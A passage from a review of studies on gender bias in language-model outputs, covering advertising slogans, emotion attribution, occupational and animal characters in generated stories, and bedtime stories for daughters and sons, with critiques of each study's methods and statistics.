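A novelist who asks for one name for a plumber may therefore get something closer to the sentence result than to the list result. Asking for a single name in a hundred separate chats would test this. Until someone does, a balanced list is weak evidence that a model's choices will be balanced when it picks one person at a time, as in a story.

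### Slogans and messages aimed at women or men

When a user asks for an advert aimed at women, some difference from an advert aimed at men is part of the request. The stereotyping is in what the model assumes women want. (Models may make similar assumptions from a user's name alone, as with the project ideas discussed under real chatbot requests.)

Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025), in *Towards Equitable AI*, had ChatGPT write roughly 100 slogans advertising a savings product to each of 17 target groups. One slogan for men was "Savings made easy, man-style!" One for women began "Savings made beautiful" and later promised empowerment. They report that women's slogans scored 14.0% for words about empowerment, compared with 3.5% for men's.

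Those percentages are not reliable. In the published table, women's scores are four times men's in all four word categories, including financial terms, and nonbinary people's scores are identical to men's in every category. Real word counts would rarely be this regular, so the calculation probably contains an error. The example slogans are better evidence, though they are only examples.

In a more careful study of political messages, *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large for short messages supporting either fossil fuels or clean energy, aimed at women or men in four age groups. A basic prompt produced only 48 messages, while a fuller one that added a US region and a theme such as patriotism or health produced 1,320, or 220 for each gender from each model.

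Islam compared vocabulary using odds ratios. Suppose "driven" makes up 25 of 500 adjectives in the messages to men and 10 of 600 in those to women. The odds are 25 to 475 for men and 10 to 590 for women, so the ratio is about 3.1. Islam adds one to every count to avoid dividing by zero, which lowers the ratio to 2.9. The paper gives 2.47 for this example, apparently by mistake. GPT-4o's nouns most associated with men included "market", "trailblazer" and "adventure", and those most associated with women included "comfort", "tradition" and "home". Llama's adjectives most associated with women included "beautiful" and "friendly", but also "independent" and "empowered".

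Islam also scored how certain each message sounded. The score is (*C* − *H*) / (*C* + *H*), where *C* is the number of words such as "will" and "must" and *H* is the number of hedges such as "might" and "could". It runs from −1 to 1. The table compares this score with the number of commands, such as "Join us".

| Model | Certainty, to women | Certainty, to men | Commands per message, to women | Commands per message, to men |
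|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.19 | −0.06 | 2.35 | 2.20 |
| Llama 3.3 | −0.32 | −0.18 | 2.17 | 2.10 |
| Mistral Large | −0.26 | −0.14 | 2.30 | 2.10 |

Messages to men scored higher for certainty than messages to women from all three models, and the gaps are statistically significant. Islam interprets this as a more assertive style for men. But messages to women contained slightly more commands, which are among the most assertive kinds of sentence, and this difference was statistically significant for Mistral.

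The certainty score is also crude. It counts "can" as a hedge, so a message telling women "Together, we can power our homes" gets the lowest possible score, although it sounds more like encouragement than doubt. It also counts "Shall we?" as certain. Some of the gap could come from models writing "together, we can" more often to women, which would still fit a stereotype, but one of women as communal rather than unsure.

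Islam concludes that the added context increases the gender differences. The evidence for this is weak, because the 48 basic messages were too few to score for style or persuasion.

### Angry men and sad women

In *Angry Men, Sad Women*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told five models to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel in response to an event. The 7,586 event descriptions, such as a serious argument with someone dear, came from a survey of people in 37 countries. The models were GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2.

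Across about 213,000 usable answers to these matched prompts, the models attributed anger to men 13,173 times and to women 7,042 times. They attributed sadness to men 6,886 times and to women 10,635 times. The gaps varied by model. The largest Llama 2 model attributed anger to men five times as often as to women, while Mistral came closest to treating them equally.

The original survey recorded each respondent's gender and emotion, so the researchers could check one model, the middle-sized Llama 2, against real answers. The model identified anger in 93% of the events that had made men angry but in only 49% of those that had made women angry. More than half of its sadness labels for women's events were wrong. The survey can't show whether men are angrier in general, because it asked everyone for an example of each emotion.

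The prompts probably increased the effect. One of the three versions told the model that it was critical to stay true to the role's characteristics. When the role is just "a woman", a model has little besides generalisations to base those characteristics on.

Later work only partly repeats the result. *From Anger to Joy* (2025), which gave models a nationality as well as a gender, again found more anger for men and more sadness and fear for women, but no gap for joy. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) instead had models infer emotions from captions about a man, a woman or a person of unstated gender. GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek and TinyLlama showed no significant gender bias, while GPT-4o mini, Mistral and Llama showed it for at least one emotion. Because TinyLlama is a very small model, these results don't clearly show that bias falls as models improve.

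### Skews against the stereotype

In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) gave models stereotyped phrases and asked for the writer's gender, rather than the reverse. They wrote 20 pairs of phrases in the style of a schoolchild, including spelling mistakes. In one pair, for example, one phrase was about wanting to be a nurse and the other about wanting to be a firefighter. Three pairs stated the writer's gender, as a check. The researchers asked each model to imagine the writer's name, age and gender ten times per phrase.

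The "inclusivity index" is the average distance between the model's answer and the stereotypical one, with a girl scored as 1, a boy as 0 and a nonbinary writer as 0.5. For GPT-3.5, it was 0.05 for the feminine phrases and 0.535 for the masculine ones. The table shows the index as the share of girls, with each nonbinary writer counted as half.

| Model | Girls for feminine phrases | Girls for masculine phrases |
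|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 25% |

GPT-3.5 named a girl every time for the firefighter phrase. It even named a girl in nine of ten cases for a child who had drawn himself as a boy with blond curls. When asked why, it mentioned diversity in five of those nine cases.

Fulgu and Capraro attribute the asymmetry to post-training. They argue that efforts to include women in traditionally male roles have gone further than efforts to include men in female ones, and that the models learned this imbalance from human feedback. They also gave GPT-4 moral dilemmas. It always rejected abusing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, but its average agreement with abusing a man was 4.2 on a seven-point scale. For torture, its answers for a woman and a man differed little. Since abuse is more central than torture to debates about gender equality, they take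 the larger gap for abuse as a further sign of post-training.

Overcorrection is a skew opposite to the familiar stereotype. People often attribute it to efforts to remove the stereotype, but that cause needs separate evidence from the skew itself. Fulgu and Capraro didn't test a model before and after post-training, and a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of how the model produced it.

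These figures may also have a simpler explanation, which is that GPT-3.5 tended to name girls as the writers of children's phrases, whatever the phrase was about. The study had no neutral phrases, which would have tested this. GPT-3.5 still followed the stereotype, naming girls far more often for feminine phrases than for masculine ones. The gap was 41 percentage points with GPT-3.5 and grew to 72 with GPT-4o.

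Including more women doesn't remove the stereotypes about them, which helps to reconcile these results with the finding that men are portrayed as angry and women as sad. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* similarly reports that women are overrepresented in stories about jobs but still stereotyped.

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) repeated the phrase experiment on ten models. Like the GPT models, two attributed masculine phrases to female writers more often than feminine phrases to male writers, while three showed the opposite pattern. The asymmetry therefore isn't common to all language models, and a user can't predict its direction without testing the model.

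Tests that ask models to judge people, instead of inventing them, more consistently show a bias in favour of women. *GenderBench* (2025), a collection of gender bias tests, found signs of preferential treatment for women. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for biases that models don't mention in their reasoning when they assess candidates. It detected 22 gender biases across six models and three tasks, all favouring women. A model that favours female applicants may still use stereotypes when it writes about women.

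*Biases in the Blind Spot* offers overcorrection in post-training only as a hypothesis, and says a proper test could compare a model before and after post-training, with the rest of the training data identical. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* compares GPT-4o with GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model, so post-training is only one of many differences. Gadhia and colleagues come closer to the proposed test, because they use stories from each training stage of OLMo 3.

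## Counts of male, female and ungendered characters in stories

Researchers can generate hundreds of stories without specifying a character's gender, then count how often the character is male, female or ungendered. The results seem contradictory. Recent models mostly write women in stories about people at work, but they favour male characters in very simple stories for small children and write hardly any female characters in stories about talking animals. OpenAI's GPT-4o shows all three patterns, so differences between the models tested can't be the only explanation.

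### People at work

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on 106 occupations. The researchers gave each model a main character's job and asked it to write the opening and setting of a story, including the character's full name. Each model wrote 75 stories per job, using a new conversation every time so that one story couldn't influence the next. A program then inferred the character's gender from the name. It was right for 98.8% of the 3,000 stories that the researchers checked by hand.

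Most models made the main character a woman in 65% to just over 80% of their stories. Across the ten models, women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 of the 106 jobs, while men reached that level in only five. The median job's actual workforce is 47% male, but in every model's stories the median job's characters were less than 20% male. Even lawyers and emergency medical workers were mostly women in the stories, although their actual workforces are balanced or slightly more male.

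The other half of the title comes from ranking the jobs from most female to most male. The researchers compared each model's ranking with two others. One used US labour statistics, and the other used ratings from a 2003 study in which people judged how male or female each job seemed. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which looks at every possible pair of jobs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

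The rank correlation runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. An example with three jobs and invented numbers shows how a model can make too many characters women and still follow the stereotype.

| Job | Women in the workforce | Women, going by people's ratings | Women in the model's stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 70% | 80% | 98% |
| Vet | 75% | 45% | 90% |
| Carpenter | 5% | 10% | 15% |

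The model's stories have a higher share of women than the workforce in every row, though the carpenter is still nearly always a man. From the highest share of women to the lowest, the model's order is librarian, vet, carpenter. The ratings have the same order, so τ between the model and the ratings is 1. In the workforce, vets come before librarians, so one of the three pairs is reversed and τ between the model and the workforce is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or 0.33.

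All ten real models matched the ratings slightly better than the labour statistics, with an average τ of about 0.65 for the ratings and 0.56 for the statistics. If we ignore ties, this means they put about 82% of the pairs of jobs in the same order as the ratings and 78% in the same order as the workforce. The statistics are also coarser, which could lower the match by itself. For example, they have one figure for "writers and authors", while people rated the two jobs separately. It is therefore safer to conclude that the models keep jobs in a familiar order than that they follow the image of a job more than its workforce.

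### The earlier ChatGPT study

Spillner (2024), in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, had already found more women than men in stories by GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT. She asked it for stories about a day in the life of people in 66 professions, half stereotypically female and half stereotypically male. GPT-3.5 wrote 1,171 stories about women, 609 about men and two about characters who were nonbinary or had no stated gender. If it had simply followed the stereotypes, the numbers of women and men would have been roughly equal.

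Spillner worked out gender by counting "she", "he" and "they" in each story. This method is crude, but nearly every story followed a single named character, and its results matched her own reading in all 90 stories she checked.

The surplus of female characters came from the stereotypically male jobs. For the stereotypically female jobs, GPT-3.5 exaggerated the stereotype, and in all but five of them it never wrote a male lead. Among the male jobs, carpenters, butchers and computer programmers were still mostly men, while pilots, professors and chefs were split roughly evenly. Astronauts, lawyers and doctors were mostly women (97% for doctors).

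Spillner points out that the jobs that switched from male to female tend to have high status and to be the usual examples in debates about bias, while manual jobs stayed male. The pattern has exceptions, since tattooists switched and programmers didn't. Men didn't move into women's jobs in the same way, so the stories have many female doctors but no male nurses.

### One gender per job

*Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models mix women and men within a job, which an overall count can't show. The researchers had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium write more than 1.5 million short profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. They asked for a name, age, gender, biography and a few other details. Like a story, a profile requires the model to invent a person.

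In the typical job, DeepSeek and Mistral each gave every profile the same gender. The more common gender made up 99% of GPT-4's profiles and 89% of Gemini's. Real occupations are far more mixed.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of job and model, the majority gender among characters was the opposite of that in the workforce. In 20 of those 27, the job is mostly male but the model made most characters women. Women are 23% of US chefs but made up 59% to 100% of chefs in the four models' stories. Gemini made 78% of engineers women, compared with 15% in reality.

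Van der Linden and colleagues distinguish two kinds of distortion. A shift raises or lowers the share of women across jobs in general. Exaggeration makes female jobs more female and male jobs more male. A model can do both, for example by writing too many female scientists and too few female electricians. They found some exaggeration in all four models, though very little in Gemini.

Their evidence on the shift is less consistent. For a job in which 36% of workers are women, they estimate that GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral raise the female share by 7 to 11 percentage points, while Gemini lowers it by 8. They estimate a drop of 6 points for all four models together, which is hard to reconcile with increases in three of the four. The examples of individual jobs are easier to trust than these averages.

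### Simple stories for children

The counts differ when the story doesn't require any character to have a job. Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, collected 148,082 stories from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and three sizes of DeepSeek-R1. The prompts asked for one or two paragraphs in words that a three-year-old would understand. Some prompts also included one, two or six items from a list of 25 traits and three kinds of ending.

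Psychological research links 11 of the traits to men, such as aggressive, reckless and logical, and 11 to women, such as caring, gossiping and indecisive. The other three are neutral. The researchers also counted a bad ending as male and a happy one as female because people tend to associate women with good things, but that link is much looser than the others.

They matched each story against a list of about 14,000 gendered words and names, without identifying a main character, and calculated what share of the matches were male. The table gives these shares, converted from the published gaps.

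| Model | No trait | One trait | Two traits | Six traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 47% | 59% | 51% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 71% | 62% | 57% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 69% | 58% | 55% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73% | 64% | 65% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 64% | 63% | 64% |

When no trait was given, every model except the smallest used more than twice as many male words as female ones. Adding a trait made the split more even, and Masoudian and colleagues conclude that traits reduce the bias whichever gender the traits are associated with.

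The drop from 72% to 64% for GPT-4o could come from the trait, from the switch to human characters or from both, because only the prompts with traits say that the story should be about humans. Without that instruction, a model asked for a toddler's story may well write about a dog or a rabbit, and models usually make such animals male if they give them a gender. A prompt that asked for humans but gave no trait would separate the two effects.

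Comparing male traits with female traits avoids this problem, since both kinds of prompt ask for humans. When prompts included one trait, GPT-4o's share of male characters was about 15 percentage points higher for male traits than for female ones. The difference was 18 points for the largest DeepSeek model and 2 for the smallest. A request for a story about recklessness therefore produces male characters more often than a request for a story about caring, although neither mentions gender.

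Some of the other figures are inconsistent. For the smallest model, the stories with female traits and those with male traits are each within two percentage points of an even split, yet its one-trait stories overall are 59% male. There are too few neutral items to explain the difference, so the results for this model need the most caution.

Masoudian and colleagues also report that two traits of the same gender have a stronger effect than one, and that a male and a female trait cancel out. Their figures for individual models support the first claim better for women than for men. A second female trait moved every model except GPT-4o further towards female characters, while a second male trait moved only two of the five models further towards male ones. With six traits the male share rose again in most models, but there are so many possible combinations of six that even 83,000 stories provide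 only sparse coverage.

When all the traits in a prompt were positive, most models' stories shifted towards women compared with stories written without traits, even if the traits were stereotypically male, such as leadership. The researchers connect this to the "women are wonderful" effect, the finding that people attach more positive qualities to women than to men. The prompts with traits also told the models to write about humans, which the baseline prompts did not, and this difference could also explain the shift.

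Larger models followed the psychological categories more closely. The researchers counted how often a trait moved a story in the expected direction, where guessing would give 50%. The three DeepSeek models scored 51%, 58% and 65%, from smallest to largest, and GPT-4o scored 65% compared with 61% for GPT-4o mini. This may not mean that larger models hold stronger stereotypes, because readers rated the smallest model worst at including the requested trait in the story. If a model ignores a trait such as "reckless", that trait can't make it more likely to write about boys.

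The agreement also varied a lot between traits. GPT-4o moved in the expected direction for 95% of stories about recklessness but only 31% of those about assertiveness. The low figure for assertiveness is surprising because the trait is central to the traditional idea of men as agentic.

A count of words can't show who has the trait. If a story about aggression has a boy who hits and a girl who cries, the count records one of each. (How models describe the characters is the subject of the next section.)

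### Talking animals

*Neutrality Bites* gave six models lines to complete, such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving". The lines used seven animals (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig and rabbit) and four places (river, farm, kitchen and store). The researchers also varied how random the output was and asked for 50 completions of up to three sentences for each combination, which produced 23,800 stories.

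They determined the animal's gender from the pronouns used for it. Because a story may also mention other characters or objects, such as a farmer or a jar of honey, they used a program to identify what each pronoun refers to. They counted stories that called the animal "it" or only repeated a noun such as "the bear" as neutral or ungendered.

Overall, 57% of the animals were neutral or ungendered, 41% (9,673) were male and 2% (513) were female. The female count may be too high, because in a check by hand, only 80% of the stories that the program had labelled female were labelled correctly.

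The last column of the table leaves out the neutral animals and gives the female share of the rest.

| Model | Neutral or ungendered | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
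| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |

GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model in the test, wrote far more male animals than GPT-4o. Mistral's 4,200 stories included nine female animals, all cats. Claude was the only model that made each of the seven animals female at least once.

The choice of animal affected the character's gender more than anything else in the prompt. Dogs were male in 67% of stories, bears in 62% and rabbits in 54%. Eight of the 3,400 bears were female. Birds were gender-neutral in 96% of stories and cats in 82%, but more than half of the female characters were cats.

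The story's setting made less difference, and the differences didn't follow the stereotype. In the kitchen, 1.8% of the animals were female, compared with 2.4% on the farm and 2.8% at the river. Changing the randomness had little effect.

### Animals in human writing

People also make most animals male. The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025) recorded the gender of more than 800 animal characters in about 300 popular children's books. It also collected the human completions that *Neutrality Bites* uses as its baseline. The models' prompts used all four places but the people's used only the river, so the table gives the models' river stories separately.

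| Who wrote the stories | Neutral or ungendered | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of children's books | 2.6% | 66.1% | 31.3% | 32% |
| People completing the river line | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| Models, river only | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 8% |
| Models, all four places | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |

*Neutrality Bites* reports that people were six times as likely as models to write a female animal, but this figure compares people's river stories with the models' stories from all four places. In river stories alone, people were just under five times as likely to do so. The models also wrote fewer male animals than people did in these stories, and they left the animal without a gender more often.

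The books are a less direct comparison because a picture book has many more sentences than a story completion, and The Pudding notes that a writer can avoid pronouns more easily in a short text. The difference in length probably explains much of the gap between 2.6% neutral animals in the books and 57% in the models' stories. It doesn't explain why females make up about a third of the gendered animals in the books but a twentieth in the models' stories.

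The human respondents were readers of The Pudding, and more of them were women than men. To hide the interest in gender, their instructions included a misleading introduction about a study from the 1980s.

In a University of Washington article (2026), Melanie Walsh, the study's senior researcher, suggests that AI companies use neutral language to avoid gender bias and have "basically erased" female animals by doing so. She presents her claim that companies use neutral language to avoid bias as a hypothesis, because outsiders can't see how most of these models were trained.

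The six models give only mixed support for a link between neutrality and missing females. OLMo 3 was the most neutral, and it also had the highest female share among the animals it did gender, not far below the human figure. Mistral was the second most neutral and had the lowest. People also leave animals without a gender, although nobody trained them to avoid bias. In The Pudding's survey, 17% of respondents used "it" and another 26% just repeated the animal's name. (Whether neutral language is a good remedy is a separate question, which comes up under remedies.)

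### Why the counts differ

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Request | Character | Gender comes from | Models from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillner | A day in the life | Adult with a job | Most frequent pronoun | 2023 | 66% women |
| *More Women, Same Stereotypes* | Story opening with a full name | Adult with a job | First name | 2024–25 | Mostly women |
| Gadhia and colleagues | Narrative about a worker | Adult with a job and education | A second model's reading | 2025 | More women than in most jobs' workforces |
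| Masoudian and colleagues | Story for a three-year-old | Anyone, or any human | All gendered words | 2024–25 | Mostly male words |
| *Neutrality Bites* | Up to three sentences | Talking animal | Pronouns for the animal | 2024–25 | Mostly neutral, then male |

The models' release dates explain little of the conflict between these studies. Three of them tested GPT-4o, which produced mostly women in one and mostly male characters in the other two. Two tested the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. Gadhia and colleagues found that it makes workers female more often than US labour statistics would suggest in all but the most male-dominated jobs, but in *Neutrality Bites* its male animals outnumber its female ones by more than three to one.

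How a study determines gender matters more. Counting all gendered words includes side characters, so a story about a girl, her father and her two brothers can count as mostly male. This could inflate the male share in Masoudian and colleagues' results. But if a large majority of the main characters were girls, side characters would be unlikely to bring the male share of gendered words to 72%, because stories of one or two paragraphs have little room for them.

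*More Women, Same Stereotypes* asks for a full name, which has a bigger effect because most first names indicate a gender. The animal prompt lets the model avoid choosing a gender, so we can't tell which it would have chosen. If every neutral animal had become female, the female share would be similar in animal stories and stories about work, at around 60% or more. That is an extreme assumption, but the neutral animals aren't a random selection. The models most often left birds and cats without a gender, and these are two of the three animals that lean female in children's books. The models may be avoiding "she" more than "he". Asking them to name each animal would test this.

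Otherwise the most likely explanation is the type of character. Spillner's study offers a little evidence for this. When she asked for children's stories about the same professions, the bias looked similar, though she didn't analyse these stories further. If that holds up, writing for children doesn't by itself make male characters predominate again, and the difference comes from the characters' jobs.

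Human fiction shows a similar divide. *Neutrality Bites* cites McCabe and colleagues (2011), who found that female human characters became more common in children's books over the twentieth century while female animals did not. Training text alone could have led a model to assign gender differently to people and animals. But this doesn't explain why the share of doctors who are female is so much higher in models' output than in the workforce, or why male words still dominate children's stories that are explicitly about humans.

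No study seems to have varied only the character. A researcher could ask one model for separate story openings about a doctor, a child, a bear and a bear who is a doctor, each giving the character's full name, and infer gender from the name. If the bear doctor is usually female and the plain bear usually male, the difference comes from the job.

### Is post-training the cause?

Many of these researchers suspect that post-training produced the surplus of women. Older models did write more male main characters. *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference* (2021) had GPT-2 write stories from titles. Among stories whose main character had a clear gender, 36% had a female main character, compared with 42% for human stories with the same titles. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* gave its job prompts to GPT-2 XL, which made 82% of the main characters men.

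*Experimental Narratives* (2023) counted 76 female and 57 male characters in 80 stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about people who create an artificial human. These counts are weaker evidence that the balance had changed by 2023 than they seem, because 28 of the stories follow the traditional plot in which a man creates a woman, so each of them has a female character.

None of these comparisons between old and new models isolates the effect of post-training. Spillner offers overcorrection only as a hypothesis, and adds that ChatGPT might have learned to write female leads from short stories published online.

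Gadhia and colleagues have the best evidence. They compared the odds of a female character in OLMo 3's base model, before any post-training, with the odds after each post-training stage. The odds were 2.31 times as high as the base model's after training on example answers, 2.77 times as high after training on preferred answers and 3.14 times as high after training on tasks with checkable results.

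Multiplying the odds that a character is a woman by the same number raises the share of women by very different amounts in different jobs. If the base model makes half the artists women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 raises that share to 76%. If it makes 2% of carpenters women, the same change raises the share to only 6%. A model can therefore increase the share of women in every job without changing how the jobs rank by that share.

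Part of the first and largest jump may come from a change in the prompt. The base model couldn't follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it a first-person description and the start of a narrative to continue, while the later versions got an ordinary request. The later stages shared a prompt, but their uncertainty ranges overlap heavily (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62), so the steady rise after the first stage could be chance.

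The first-stage training data don't explain the jump either. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and the workers mentioned in the study's 15 jobs were usually men. Gadhia and colleagues did not do the same check on the preferred answers from the second stage, which could also have introduced a preference for female characters.

In a preliminary test, the base model's share of female workers was already higher than in the labour statistics for nearly all of the 84 jobs, so post-training can't have caused the difference. The base model may have learned to do this from recent web text, some of it written by earlier chatbots, but nobody has tested that explanation.

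If post-training does add female characters, it seems to do so selectively, since GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 both went through it and still wrote almost no female animals. *Neutrality Bites* proposes that developers paid attention to occupations such as doctor and flight attendant but overlooked animals. OLMo 3 would be a good model for testing this idea, because its developers have published the version from every training stage. Running the animal prompt on each version would show whether "she" was already rare in the base model or became rare later.

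## How generated stories describe women and men, girls and boys

According to *Neutrality Bites*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) found that GPT-3 described feminine characters mainly by their appearance and associated masculine ones with power. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 without the post-training that chatbots now go through, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Much of the later evidence comes from bedtime stories. Parents ask chatbots for these, often mentioning a daughter or a son. Such a request gives the child's gender but not the main character's, although a model may well choose a heroine for a girl. If the stories for girls and boys differ, the cause could be the model's choice of main character or the way it writes about main characters of each gender.

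### Stories for daughters and stories for sons

*Once Upon a Bias* compares bedtime stories that 16 models wrote for daughters and for sons. Muthukumarana and colleagues asked for stories of 100 to 200 words and varied only the storyteller, the country the family came from, and whether the child was a daughter or a son. They used 35 countries and 12 storytellers, from grandmother to family doctor, and had each model write five stories for every combination. After they removed refusals, empty replies and other failures, 62,873 of the planned 67,200 stories remained. Ten of the models date from 2024, and the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.6.

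They then counted words from published lists. Agency and communion have one list each. Sociability, morality, ability and assertiveness have two each, one for the high end of the trait and one for the low end. Two short lists cover career and family. A program left out negated words, so "not kind" didn't count as kindness. The counts cover every character, not only the hero.

To compare the two sets of stories, the researchers used the log-rate ratio:

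*G* = ln(rate in sons' stories ÷ rate in daughters' stories)

*G* is 0 if the rates are equal, positive if sons' stories use the words more often, and negative if daughters' stories do. Agency words appeared 32.14 times per thousand words in daughters' stories and 34.88 times in sons', which is 8.5% more often, so *G* is ln(34.88 ÷ 32.14) = 0.082. Communion words appeared 49.33 times per thousand in daughters' stories and 46.00 times in sons', which is almost 7% less often, so *G* is −0.070.

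Recipient stereotype alignment (RSA) combines the two:

RSA = *G*(agency) − *G*(communion) = 0.082 − (−0.070) = 0.152

As a ratio, the same result is 65.2 agency words for every 100 communion words in daughters' stories and 75.8 in sons' stories, which is 16% more. An adjusted RSA, which compares daughters with sons only within the same model, country and storyteller, is almost the same at 0.151, with an uncertainty range of 0.141 to 0.161.

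The difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. The published totals imply that the average story had about 186 words. At that length, a daughter's story would contain about six agency words and a son's about six and a half.

### Which traits differ

The finer lists show where the difference comes from. The percentages in this table are the adjusted ones.

| Words for | Daughters' stories, per 1,000 words | Sons' stories, per 1,000 words | Difference for sons |
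|---|---|---|---|
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| High morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

Only the warm, sociable part of communion is more common in daughters' stories. Sons' stories have slightly more words for goodness and 19% more words for low morality. One possible reason is that sons' stories include more adventures, and adventures usually have villains, but the word counts can't confirm this.

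In surveys, the remaining gap between men and women may lie mainly in assertiveness, but in the models' stories ability words are also 13% more common for sons than for daughters. This looks more like the older stereotype of men as both more capable and more assertive than women.

The career result is the most dramatic but also the least reliable. The list of career words has only eight entries, such as "salary" and "corporation", and all the stories together contained 320 matches, or about one for every 200 stories. Three of the models never used any of the words. A story about a baker or an astronaut would usually count as having nothing to do with careers, so the doubled rate of these words in stories for sons doesn't show that sons hear more about jobs.

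RSA can also mislead when read alone. Sons' stories contain fewer words for both high and low sociability, but the drop is slightly larger for low sociability, at about 17%. This makes the RSA for sociability slightly positive, which could be misread as meaning that sons' stories are more sociable.

### Differences between models, storytellers and countries

Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, produced too few usable stories to compare. The other 15 all had a higher ratio of agency words to communion words in sons' stories than in daughters'. The difference ranged from 2.5% for Mistral 7B, which could be chance, to 49% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the newest model in the study, so although it is only one model, its result is a reason not to assume that the problem is going away.

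Models reached similar scores in different ways. GPT-4.1 used about the same number of agency words for sons and daughters but 6% fewer communion words for sons. Gemma 3 12B used 10% more agency words for sons and about the same number of communion words for both. Word use differed far more between models than between sons and daughters. In stories for daughters, Gemma 3 12B used agency words 2.7 times as often as GPT-OSS 20B.

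The researchers had five stories for each combination, so they repeated the comparison five times. All 15 models had a positive RSA every time, but its size varied. GPT-4.1's RSA ranged from 0.02 to 0.11, and its agency gap changed direction between rounds. A study with one story per combination could easily have overstated or missed the effect for a single model.

The direction was also the same for all 12 storytellers. To test whether the storyteller's gender mattered, the researchers compared four pairs, such as mother with father and aunt with uncle. Agency words were 7.5% more common for sons than for daughters when a woman told the story and 9.6% more common when a man did, but the gap between these two figures could be due to chance. The storyteller's gender made the clearest difference for sociable words. Sons' stories had 11% fewer of them than daughters' when a woman told the story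 and 18% fewer when a man did.

Averaged across models, each gap also had the same direction for every country. The agency gap ranged from 0.4% for families from the Philippines to 16% for families from Iran, and the communion gap from under 2% for India to 13% for Japan. Individual models sometimes reversed the pattern for a particular country. All the stories were in English and the prompt only mentioned where the family came from, so these figures describe what the models associate with a country's name and are not evidence of how parents there tell stories.

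### Do readers notice what the word counts measure?

Muthukumarana and colleagues had three people read 50 matched pairs of stories and judge, on a scale from −2 to 2, which story in each pair put more emphasis on agency, communion, ability, career and family. The readers were fluent English speakers aged 18 to 25 with engineering backgrounds, all from Sri Lanka's main language community, Sinhala.

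The raters agreed well with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was between 0.76 and 0.80 for every quality except career, which had only 13 usable pairs. Agreement was only 0.11 among the participants who rated gender bias in news for Wessel and colleagues. Readers seem to find it much easier to judge which story has the warmer characters than whether a text is biased.

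The researchers then used a rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, to check whether the pairs with the largest gaps in word counts also had the largest gaps in the readers' ratings.

| Quality | Correlation between word counts and readers' ratings |
|---|---|
| Communion | 0.672 |
| Agency | 0.249 |
| Family | 0.120 |
| Ability | 0.044 |

Only the communion result is clearly different from zero. Counting communion words is therefore a reasonable substitute for asking people how warm a story is, at least for stories like these, but counting agency or ability words isn't a reasonable substitute for asking about those traits.

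Part of the problem is that the stories are short. Each has about six agency words, so two stories can easily differ by three or four by chance, which weakens any correlation. But communion words are only about one and a half times as common, and they matched the ratings much better, so length can't be the whole explanation. Warmth may also be easier to detect from vocabulary. A story about a kind child tends to contain the word "kind" or a similar word, but a story can describe a girl climbing out of a window at night to fetch the doctor without calling her brave or determined.

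The 8.5% gap is thus solid evidence that the models choose different words for daughters and sons, but weak evidence that the characters in daughters' stories do less. The readers' judgments could have settled this more directly, but the paper reports only their agreement and the correlations, not whether they found more agency in the sons' stories on average.

A model that the paper calls "GPT Astra-6" also rated the same pairs using the same criteria, but its agreement with the readers was only 0.18 to 0.36, where 0 again means chance agreement. Vague criteria probably don't explain the low agreement, since the readers agreed with each other. Using this judge to rate all 62,873 stories would produce many doubtful ratings.

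Model judges did better at identifying which associations in generated stories were harmful. Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, put this question to people and models and found that their answers broadly agreed. But the models overestimated the harm of associations involving gender, so a model judge may also raise false alarms.

### Swapping the model's internal activations

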